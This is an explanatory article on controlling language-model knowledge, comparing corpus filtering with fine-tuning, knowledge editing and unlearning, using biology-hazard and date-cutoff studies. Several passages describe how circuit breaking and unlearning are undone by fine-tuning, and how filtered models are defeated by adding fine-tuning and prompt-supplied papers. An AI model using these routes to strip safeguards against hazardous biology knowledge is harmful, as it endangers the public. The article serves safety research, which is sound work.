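# Choosing Training Data or Changing the Weights: Which Controls a Language Model More Reliably?

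## What are the two ways to control a model, and what counts as reliable?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Most of what a model can state, and much of how it responds, comes from the text its developer trained it on. Developers often want to steer the result, and may want a model that knows little about dangerous pathogens, names the current holder of an office, takes no side in an election, or does not recite a copyrighted novel. They can choose which text goes into training, or they can take a model that has already finished training and change its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Many developers do both. The two approaches go wrong in different ways because of how training works.

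### How a model comes to hold a fact

Training starts from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The weights fix those probabilities, and since the weights start out random, so do the guesses. At each position in the text the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows:

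loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then works out, for every weight at once, which small change would lower the average loss over a batch of text. That set of directions is the gradient. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, write the update in its simplest form:

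θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇J(θₖ)

Here θₖ is the set of all weights after k steps, J is the average loss, ∇J is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A model holds a fact only in the sense that its weights make certain continuations probable. This procedure doesn't assign the fact to a particular place in the model.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how that probability builds up. They resumed training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart. The probability of the key phrase jumped after each appearance, then fell as training continued on other text. The jump was largest for the exact sentence from the passage, smaller for a paraphrase and smallest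 for a statement that combined several sentences. When the researchers reworded the passage at each appearance, the gap between the exact sentence and the paraphrase almost closed. Identical repetition produced a higher peak but faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the probability was about the same with either method.

How well a model learns a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the training data and in how many wordings. A single document that a filter misses may have little effect. A fact repeated on thousands of pages is much harder to keep out, because the filter has to catch most of those pages.

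### The stages of training

Developers run this procedure in stages, and few publish the details. The Allen Institute for AI published them for Olmo 3, a later family of open models with 7 and 32 billion weights. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web crawls and academic papers. In the second stage, the team used 100 billion tokens from a smaller collection chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering. They then trained the model on another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents so that it could handle long inputs. These stages produced a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant.

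The Olmo 3 team post-trained the base model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a reward, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining corpus. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model took roughly 56 days to train, about 47 for the stages up to the base model and about nine for post-training.

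The late phase of training on selected data is usually called midtraining or annealing. Liu and colleagues note that midtraining has no standard definition, and use the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes specialised text with general text. *ReMiT* (2026) associates it with a shift towards higher-quality data and a rapid fall in the learning rate. A survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), also includes extending the model to long inputs. The phase matters for control because a model can still learn unwanted material from it if only the main corpus is filtered. For this reason *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering biology text, filtered both its main corpus of 500 billion tokens and its annealing set of 50 billion.

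### Two families of methods

Data selection means deciding what a model trains on, before or during pretraining, including the late phase. A developer can remove documents (data filtering), repeat some, add new ones, and choose when each kind enters training. Weight-level methods change a model that is already trained. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller dataset. Knowledge editing calculates a change to selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Unlearning changes the model so that it no longer shows some knowledge it learned.

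The two families overlap, because all training changes weights and fine-tuning depends on chosen data just as pretraining does. The methods differ in when the developer makes the choice and how directly they target particular weights. Filtering data doesn't target particular weights. In fine-tuning, the developer picks the examples and the gradient determines which weights move, while an editing method selects a few weight matrices and computes the change. Synthetic document fine-tuning lies on the border between the families. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a finished assistant on generated documents with the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

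A developer who discovers a gap in a data filter after pretraining has to repeat most of the training to fix it. Ettinger and colleagues estimated that the whole run for the 32-billion-weight Olmo model cost $2.75 million, at $2 per processor-hour, using a recipe they had already worked out. Changing the weights directly avoids that expense, but anyone with a copy of the weights can do it, including people who want to reverse what the developer did.

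As an invented example, suppose many web pages state that Ilse Maren is the mayor of a town called Tarnwick.

- **Omission.** Before pretraining, the developer removes every page that names Maren as mayor. The model should end up unable to name her.
- **Fine-tuning.** The trained model answers "Maren". The developer trains it further on a few hundred questions and answers that give the office to Peter Voss.
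- **Editing.** The developer computes a change to a few weight matrices so that "The mayor of Tarnwick is" continues with "Voss".
- **Unlearning.** The developer adjusts the trained model until it no longer names Maren, and supplies no successor.

Omission and unlearning both aim for a model that lacks something, while fine-tuning and editing aim to replace it with something else. A fair comparison should match methods that have the same goal, so unlearning should be compared with omission, and an edit with training on a corpus in which the pages already name Voss.

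### Five tests of reliable control

Research on editing defines the first three tests exactly. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses "reliability" narrowly to mean the share of target questions on which the model's most probable answer is the new one. That covers only the first test, whether **the intended effect** appears.

**Generality** is how far the change extends to related questions. Yao and colleagues measure accuracy on rewordings of the target question. They also measure what they call portability, which is whether the model can handle a synonym for the subject, the reversed question and a consequence one step away. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives the example of a model that has been updated with a new president of the United States and should now also give that president's party correctly. Rewordings are much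 easier to get right. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the editing method ROME reached 95% on rewordings in one of the data sets that Yao and colleagues used, and 51% on one-step consequences.

**Locality** is how well a method leaves the model's other behavior unchanged. For an edit, it is the share of unrelated questions on which the model gives the same answer before and after. An edit can succeed and still have poor locality. In the same 2023 comparison, fine-tuning a single layer of GPT-J produced the new answer in 99.9% of cases on another data set, but left only 1% of the answers outside the edit unchanged. Data selection has no "before" model to compare against, so O'Brien and colleagues had to train a matching model on the unfiltered corpus and compare scores. That takes a lot of compute, and the result is coarser than the measure for edits because it relies on averages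 on general tests.

**Durability** is how much further training a change survives. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, a small, old model, then fine-tuned it on unrelated material. The model lost the edited facts more often than 100 facts it had learned in pretraining, though one editing method nearly closed the gap on three of four tasks. The edits had already lowered the model's recall of the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed through fine-tuning, so the edits were not fully local.

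When the goal is for a model to lack some information, such as Maren's name, further training can test whether it does, but the strength of the evidence depends on the training text. If the name comes back after training on text that never mentions her, it was in the weights all along. Training on text that names her proves less, because any model can learn a name from its training text. In that case, researchers should measure how quickly the model learns the name compared with a model that never had it.

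**Predictability** is whether the developer can tell the outcome before doing the work. It is rarely among the formal metrics, but a method that works on average is hard to rely on if its results in particular cases are surprising. Small trials partly address this for data selection. Ettinger and colleagues trained small models first to make decisions about the corpus, but had to build special measures because small models often score no better than chance on the real tests. Liu and colleagues found that a simple count of the vocabulary shared by the midtraining data and the later task predicted the gain closely in models with 70 million weights (a correlation of 0.87), and less closely in larger ones. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) still describes the choice of data for the late phase of training large models as empirical, without a principled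 account behind it.

Both methods can produce unexpected results. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology to the late phase of training, expecting to reduce a filtered model's knowledge further, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the model's test scores. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that some failed edits began to work after fine-tuning on unrelated data, which raised the success rate in one setting by 3.4 percentage points.

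Applied to the mayor of Tarnwick, the tests come out as follows.

| Test | Omission | Fine-tuning | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | Does the model fail to name Maren? | Does it answer "Voss" to the training questions? | Does the edited sentence continue with "Voss"? | Does it stop naming Maren? |
| Generality | Can it still infer the name from pages the filter missed, such as a letter Maren signed at the town hall? | Does it address a letter to the mayor to Voss? | Asked what office Voss holds, does it answer "mayor of Tarnwick"? | Does the name stay away in another language, or after a hint? |
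| Locality | Does it describe Tarnwick's harbour as well as an unfiltered twin? | Do the mayors of other towns stay the same? | Does it still give Maren's earlier career correctly? | Does it keep the rest of Tarnwick's history? |
| Durability | Does the name stay absent after training on unrelated text? | Does "Voss" survive training for customer service? | Does "Voss" survive the same training? | Does "Maren" return after training on unrelated text? |
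| Predictability | Could a small trial have shown how many missed pages are too many? | Could the developer have said how many examples it would take? | Could the developer have known that this edit would succeed? | Could the developer have foreseen what else would go? |

### Four things to control

The mayor's name is a piece of knowledge, something a model can state or use. Developers also care about the political views a model states, its behaviour (whether it flatters, insults or refuses) and verbatim reproduction, the output of training text word for word. Views and behaviour are mostly propensities, meaning what a model tends to do or favour. For example, a model can understand an insult and not use it. Verbatim reproduction involves both knowledge and propensity, since the model must have stored the exact sequence and be inclined to produce it.

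Which family of methods works may depend on whether the target is precise knowledge or a general tendency. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering gave lasting protection against unwanted biology knowledge, while earlier studies that filtered out toxic or harmful text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge, whereas toxicity or a readiness to comply requires no precise knowledge and can emerge without the filtered text. This hypothesis is meant to reconcile results from different models and filters, and their experiments did not test it directly.

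Ignorance and reluctance are also hard to tell apart from a model's answers. A model that declines to name the mayor may know the name, and a model that never learned the name will give it if the prompt includes a newspaper article that mentions it. O'Brien and colleagues found this second pattern in models trained on filtered data, which answered biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage before the question.

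The tests need adjusting for each of the four. Political questions have no single right answer, so the intended effect is a shift in the model's answers across many questions. A close paraphrase counts as a success if the aim is to stop verbatim reproduction, but as a failure if the aim is to remove the knowledge.

### WMDP-Bio, MMLU and the meaning of chance

Two multiple-choice tests recur in research on removing knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, a public proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, asks about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and experts removed questions they judged sensitive. The team kept 122 such questions private and found that models scored about the same on them as on the public set, both before and after unlearning, which supports using harmless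 questions as a proxy. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help make a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

Each question has four options, so a model that knows none of the answers and guesses blindly scores 25% on average. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 50% corresponds to knowing a third of the answers. On a test of 868 questions, pure guessing scores between about 22% and 28% nineteen times in twenty, so small departures from 25% mean little.

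But a model can guess better than chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio test, four points below the 50% at which they stopped training their unfiltered model. They therefore also used two other versions of the test. One is a subset of 868 questions that leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model never sees the options side by side.

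Researchers use the second test, MMLU, mainly to check locality. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, taking questions from practice exams and similar sources. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Like the first test, it offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25% on average. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated that experts would score about 90%. Researchers still read the two tests together, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), where the WMDP-Bio score should fall while the MMLU score holds steady.

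MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, so it can hide a loss in one of them. When Li and colleagues applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, its WMDP-Bio score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and its MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its score on MMLU's virology questions dropped sharply. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues report high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects unrelated to biology. MMLU has also become easy for current models. Ettinger and colleagues list 86.4% for their best Olmo model and 88.8% for Qwen 3 32B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, which are close to the estimated score for experts. A method could therefore do some damage to a model's harder skills without lowering its MMLU score.

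## Does leaving a subject out of the corpus keep a model ignorant of it?

To leave a subject out, a developer first has to find the documents about it among hundreds of millions. That is far too many for people to read, so a program sorts them, and it mistakenly keeps some documents on the subject and removes some harmless ones.

### What a filter misses and what it removes by mistake

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, and 10,000 of them (1%) deal with the unwanted subject. The filter catches 95% of those documents (its recall) but also removes 3% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

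unwanted documents left in = 10,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 500

harmless documents removed = 990,000 × 0.03 = 29,700

Only 9,500 of the 39,200 documents the filter removes are about the subject, a precision of 24%. Precision falls quickly as the subject becomes rarer. If only 0.1% of the corpus were about the subject, the same filter would remove 950 documents about it and 29,970 unrelated ones, a precision of 3%.

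A model learns a fact better the more often it appears, so whether the 500 leftover documents matter depends on what they contain. A fact that appeared in 200 of the unwanted documents would still appear in about ten. A fact that appeared in only five would have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of disappearing completely, provided the filter's mistakes are independent of one another. They may not be, since a filter built from scientific papers could catch nearly every paper on a subject and miss most of the forum posts.

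Adding a second, more careful check saves harmless documents but lets more unwanted ones through. Suppose a classifier reviews the 39,200 documents and restores 90% of the harmless ones, but also 5% of the unwanted ones. The number of harmless documents lost falls from 29,700 to 2,970, while the number of unwanted documents left in the corpus rises from 500 to 975. No filter setting avoids this trade-off, so the developer has to decide which mistake is worse.

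### Filtering biology out of 550 billion tokens

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on the complete corpus and others on filtered versions of it. The filters were meant to remove the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio tests. All the models had the same architecture and trained on 550 billion tokens, so any difference between them comes from the filtering or from chance variation between runs.

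Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To compile it, the team started with 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had collected as examples of unwanted material. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to extract terms unlikely to occur in ordinary text, and kept a term only if the unwanted papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled collection. A document with fewer than two listed terms stays in the corpus, and about 92% of the main corpus passed at this stage. Looking up strings takes very little compute, which matters for a corpus of 410 million documents.

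The second stage is a small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores each flagged document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The threshold is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a low score can remove a document. The labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, so the team also had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other forms.

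The blocklist alone caught 98% of the unwanted documents in a test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The test set contained many ordinary biology papers, which are hard to tell apart from the unwanted documents by vocabulary alone.

O'Brien and colleagues focused on two combinations. Their "strong" filter uses only the blocklist and removes every flagged document. This removed 8.42% of the main corpus (about 34.5 million documents) and 9.36% of the annealing set, the smaller collection used late in training. Their "weak" filter treats the main corpus the same way but runs the annealing set through both the blocklist and the classifier, and removes 4.96% of it. They replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

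Applying both stages to both collections required the most computation, adding 0.83% to the amount needed for training. The weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% went into generating example documents for the classifier, and less than a third went into running the classifier over the text. Filtering therefore takes almost no computation compared with the training run, which the developer would have to repeat if the filter had a mistake.

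### What the filtered models did not know

The team compared the models on its two revised versions of WMDP-Bio because the original is too easy to guess. Three capable models that saw only the original's answer options scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the chance rate, and all three answered 405 of the same questions correctly. One revised version removes those 405 questions, almost a third of the test, leaving 868.

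The unfiltered model scored 73% on these guessable questions and 43% on the remaining 868. The weakly filtered model scored 57% and 34%. Much of the apparent leftover knowledge on the original test is therefore skill at guessing. The version with the options hidden has 1,076 questions. For each question, the program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts it for length, and counts the answer with the highest result as the model's choice.

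| Main corpus | Annealing set | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist ("strong") | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist ("weak") | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

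All three filtered models score about ten points above chance when they can see the answer options, but within the range expected from guessing when the options are hidden. The margin therefore probably comes from clues in the options, though the test cannot rule out that the models still know some biology.

If the filter had removed multiple-choice questions along with the biology, lack of practice with them could also have lowered the scores. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at ten points.

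Filtering did little damage elsewhere. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The average over four general tests (MMLU, one on physical common sense and two on completing passages) rose slightly with the weak filter. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the training documents had so little effect, and concluded that developers have more reason to worry about filtering too little than too much. However, standard tests may miss some losses.

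The unfiltered model was a weak baseline. It scored only 11 points above chance with the options hidden, and well below Zephyr-7B, a model of similar size, on the original test. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a fairly weak model. We don't yet know how well the same filter would work on a model that learns much more from each document.

### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

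A developer could instead train on everything and suppress the biology afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier work had found to be among the hardest safeguards of this kind to undo. Circuit breaking changes activations, the numbers a model's layers compute as it processes text. It adds small trainable matrices at several layers, six of 32 in this case. Training keeps the activations close to the originals on harmless text, but turns them to right angles with the originals on unwanted text so that later layers can no longer use the information in them. A second version also disturbs the activations during training, to find and suppress knowledge that would otherwise stay hidden.

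Before anyone tampered with the models, the two approaches performed about equally well. Circuit breaking scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, filtering scored slightly lower when the options were hidden, and both did little harm to general ability. Against attacks through the prompt, circuit breaking held up better when the prompt contained 16 solved examples, while filtering held up better on average when a program had optimised the prompt to extract answers.

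The team first fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the unwanted biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so the knowledge was still in the circuit-broken weights. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents and could remove the safeguard without noticing.

In the harder test, the team trained the models on the unwanted papers themselves, the same body of work the questions came from, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The longest run in ten earlier studies of similar safeguards was 3,000 steps. The circuit-broken model returned to the level of the unfiltered model after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved, as any model would when trained on the source of the questions, but after 10,000 steps they were still below the unfiltered model. O'Brien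 and colleagues report an advantage over circuit breaking of more than a factor of ten. They call the result resistance rather than robustness because they expect that enough good data would eventually teach a filtered model the subject.

The 300 million tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of the original training, and a run took 17 hours on two processors. Someone who can train for 100 steps can almost certainly train for thousands more. The team argues that collecting the text is the greater obstacle. WMDP's data and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and they cover a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how the effort of gathering it relates to the result. Filtering delays someone who already has a good collection of papers, and it offers more protection against someone who has only a downloaded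 model and some general text.

Developers can also combine the two methods. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to prompts with solved examples and to direct manipulation of its activations, while its other scores stayed about the same.

### When the missing information is in the prompt

A model that learned nothing about a subject in training can still use information about it in a prompt. To measure how much this undermines filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered them both ways.

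The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but close to the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt. The small remaining gap may mean that background knowledge helps a model to read, but the experiment did not test this. Circuit breaking did much better here. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the answer was in the prompt, because the method interferes with the processing of biology text wherever the text comes from.

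The team then combined the two attacks by fine-tuning a model on the unwanted papers and giving it the abstract in the prompt. None of the defences withstood this, including filtering and circuit breaking together. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the prompt supplies the information that the filter kept out.

How serious this weakness is depends on where the information comes from. Many assistants can now search the web, so filtering the training corpus does little to limit what they can find. But someone who already has the paper can also read it themselves, so the model adds less. A developer who keeps the weights private can even make use of the weakness by giving a filtered model a database of sensitive biology only when it works for approved researchers.

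### Removing tokens instead of documents

A travel blog may devote one paragraph to a tropical disease. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the entire blog, and a model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scattered quotations in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and tried two methods. In loss masking, the medical tokens remain in the context, but the training program leaves them out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. In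 token removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original token. Token removal gives stronger protection but leaves gaps in the text.

Both methods need a label for every token, and nobody has a large collection of text labelled that way. Rathi and Radford took Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They identified 600 medical features and counted a token as medical if it activated at least two of them strongly, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule extends the label to a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not only its last word. Labelling the entire corpus this way would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to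 train a much smaller classifier. Its labels still differed from the original ones on about 11% of tokens.

They then varied the strictness of the filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million weights on each filtered corpus. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. In the 1.8-billion-weight models, both kinds of filter brought scores on two medical exams close to chance. Token filtering的 slightly lowered performance in biology and had no visible effect on less related subjects. It also cut the share of correct answers to open-ended medical questions at least tenfold.

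To find out whether larger models would overcome the filter, Rathi and Radford measured a model's loss on medical papers and asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For Rathi and Radford's largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The second figure means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Both figures grew with model size, which is encouraging because a larger model could have learned more from the medical text that a filter misses. The 7,000 figure deserves some caution, since the paper's models span two orders of magnitude in computation, and a factor this large appears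 to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one. Rathi and Radford also warn that the slowdown could begin to shrink with size in much larger models, if these learn a subject from a handful of examples.

Rathi and Radford tested durability by fine-tuning every model on medical text and counting the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. RMU trains a finished model so that its activations on unwanted text point in a random direction. At 1.8 billion weights, token removal required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking three times as many and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. The RMU model had looked the most ignorant at the start, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

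The factor of 1.5 is much smaller than the advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. The two studies differ in subject, model size and rival method, and they also measure different tasks, one predicting ordinary medical prose and the other answering specialist questions. Filtering withstood retraining better than the weight-level method in both, but the size of its lead in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another. As the models grew, the retraining needed to catch up shrank as a share of pretraining for every method, and it shrank fastest for RMU.

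One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others normally. The model with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not start refusing ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They argue that refusal here only requires a model to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. That ability would not help a model refuse questions on one branch of medicine while answering those on another, and filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Toxic language is a different problem, since the words are familiar and only the way people use them makes them toxic.

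When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it removes harmless material, so the model needs more training to recover what it lost. The filter's effectiveness also fell steeply the later in training they switched it on. A developer therefore can't train on unfiltered text for most of a run and expect filtering at the end to make up for it.

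### Models that stop at a given year

Some developers leave out everything written after a certain date, mainly so that historians and economists can ask a model what people might have predicted. Ordinary models are unsuitable because their training data describes what happened. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish text from before 1918, lists several such series, including one of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022 and another with one model for every year from 1999 to 2024.

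These models are also a useful test of whether omitting a subject keeps a model ignorant of it. Filtering by date looks easy, since every book has a year of publication, and the test questions are easy to write. A model whose training data stops in 1930 should know nothing about the Second World War.

Leaving a subject out of the corpus does not always keep a model ignorant of it, because text about the subject can slip in unnoticed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, the largest model of this kind that its creators knew of in April 2026. They ran a classifier over the corpus to find documents with anachronistic phrases. An earlier, smaller version still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-weight model learned some details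 of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues name two common routes for such leaks: modern documents with the wrong date in the catalogue, and old books with a later introduction or footnotes.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured how much knowledge of later events leaks into a model trained on old text. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes. They then asked it and several similar models about 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The strict grading standard required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the correct information.

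| Model | Last year of text | Events before the cutoff, strict / relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 1930 | 2.9% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| talkie, assistant | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| GPT-1900, assistant | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 1913 | 0.9% / 6.1% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, assistant | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |

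The leakage is very low, but most of these models also recall little about events they were supposed to learn. A model that can date only 6% of earlier events would probably fail to date most later ones even if it had been trained on texts about them. The assistant version of talkie offers the best evidence, because under the relaxed standard it answered more than half of the earlier questions and fewer than one in a hundred of the later ones. But it scored 0.0% on the later questions under the strict standard even though its creators had found that it knew about the war, so questions about single events can miss knowledge that comes out in conversation.

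Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the library catalogue, which filed journals and other series under the year they began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass as a work from before 1913. Such errors are correlated, because one wrong assumption about a catalogue lets in whole runs of a journal, and a calculation that assumes independent mistakes leaves them out.

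Post-training can bring modern material back too. Levine and colleagues built their first examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but later used a modern Claude model to judge the answers. They accept that this shaped the result. After that stage, the smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each answer in their training examples to words from its historical source and common function words.

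Filtering a corpus by date removes a great deal besides the later events. Talkie does worse on standard tests than a model of the same design that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closes only about half the gap. The team suspects that errors in the scanned text and the narrower range of subjects explain the rest.

Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it knows is easier than filtering its training data, but it is unreliable, and even a filter that lets a little material through keeps out far more. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that a model revealed more knowledge from after the cutoff when the prompt asked it to assume that the date was 1 May 2009 than when the prompt told it to use only information from before that date, though the two instructions mean the same thing. Putting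 the instruction before the question also worked better than putting it after. Models that have read economic statistics also recall them when told to respect an earlier cutoff, according to work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues cited in *Reading or Remembering?* (2026).

### What developers disclose about their own filters

Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic filtering for safety, and cite documents that OpenAI, Google and Meta published in 2024 and 2025. Those documents contain little detail about how the filtering works. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements from several developers, including Anthropic, and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, how it did so or how well it worked. One of their examples was gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI had released publicly.

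Without such details, outsiders cannot tell whether a released model lacks the knowledge or has it but doesn't show it. They can fine-tune an open model, though not a closed one, and watch how quickly its scores rise, but they have no otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the secrecy to competition between companies and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

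## Can knowledge be removed after training?

A developer who discovers unwanted knowledge after pretraining can try to make the model unlearn it. The ideal result is the model the developer would have had by leaving the text out and training again from the beginning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define this ideal, retrain equivalence, by comparing the two models' predictions on m test inputs:

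d = (1/m) Σ ‖prediction of unlearned model − prediction of retrained model‖²

The unlearned model passes if d is no larger than a small tolerance ε. To pass, it must closely match the retrained model's behavior, not just lose the fact. If someone asks a retrained model who the mayor of Tarnwick is, it might guess a plausible name or say that it doesn't know. An unlearned model that produces gibberish whenever a prompt contains the word "Tarnwick" fails the test, even though it doesn't name Maren.

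Comparing a large unlearned model with one retrained without the data would require the very retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, so most studies rely on scores on benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio and MMLU instead.

### Gradient ascent and RMU

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. The program takes a batch from the forget set (the text the model should forget), computes the loss on it, and finds the gradient g. Training would subtract the gradient from the weights, but gradient ascent adds it:

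θ′ = θ + η g

Each unlearning step makes the actual next tokens in the forget set less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so the process has no natural stopping point. It also changes weights that the model uses for other text, so long runs often ruin the model.

One common fix, gradient difference, also trains the model normally on text worth keeping during unlearning. Another, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the current probability of the text to be forgotten with its probability under the original model. NPO pushes the current probability down more weakly as it falls further below the original.

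RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, works on activations instead of output probabilities. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains the other copy to minimise this loss:

L = E‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

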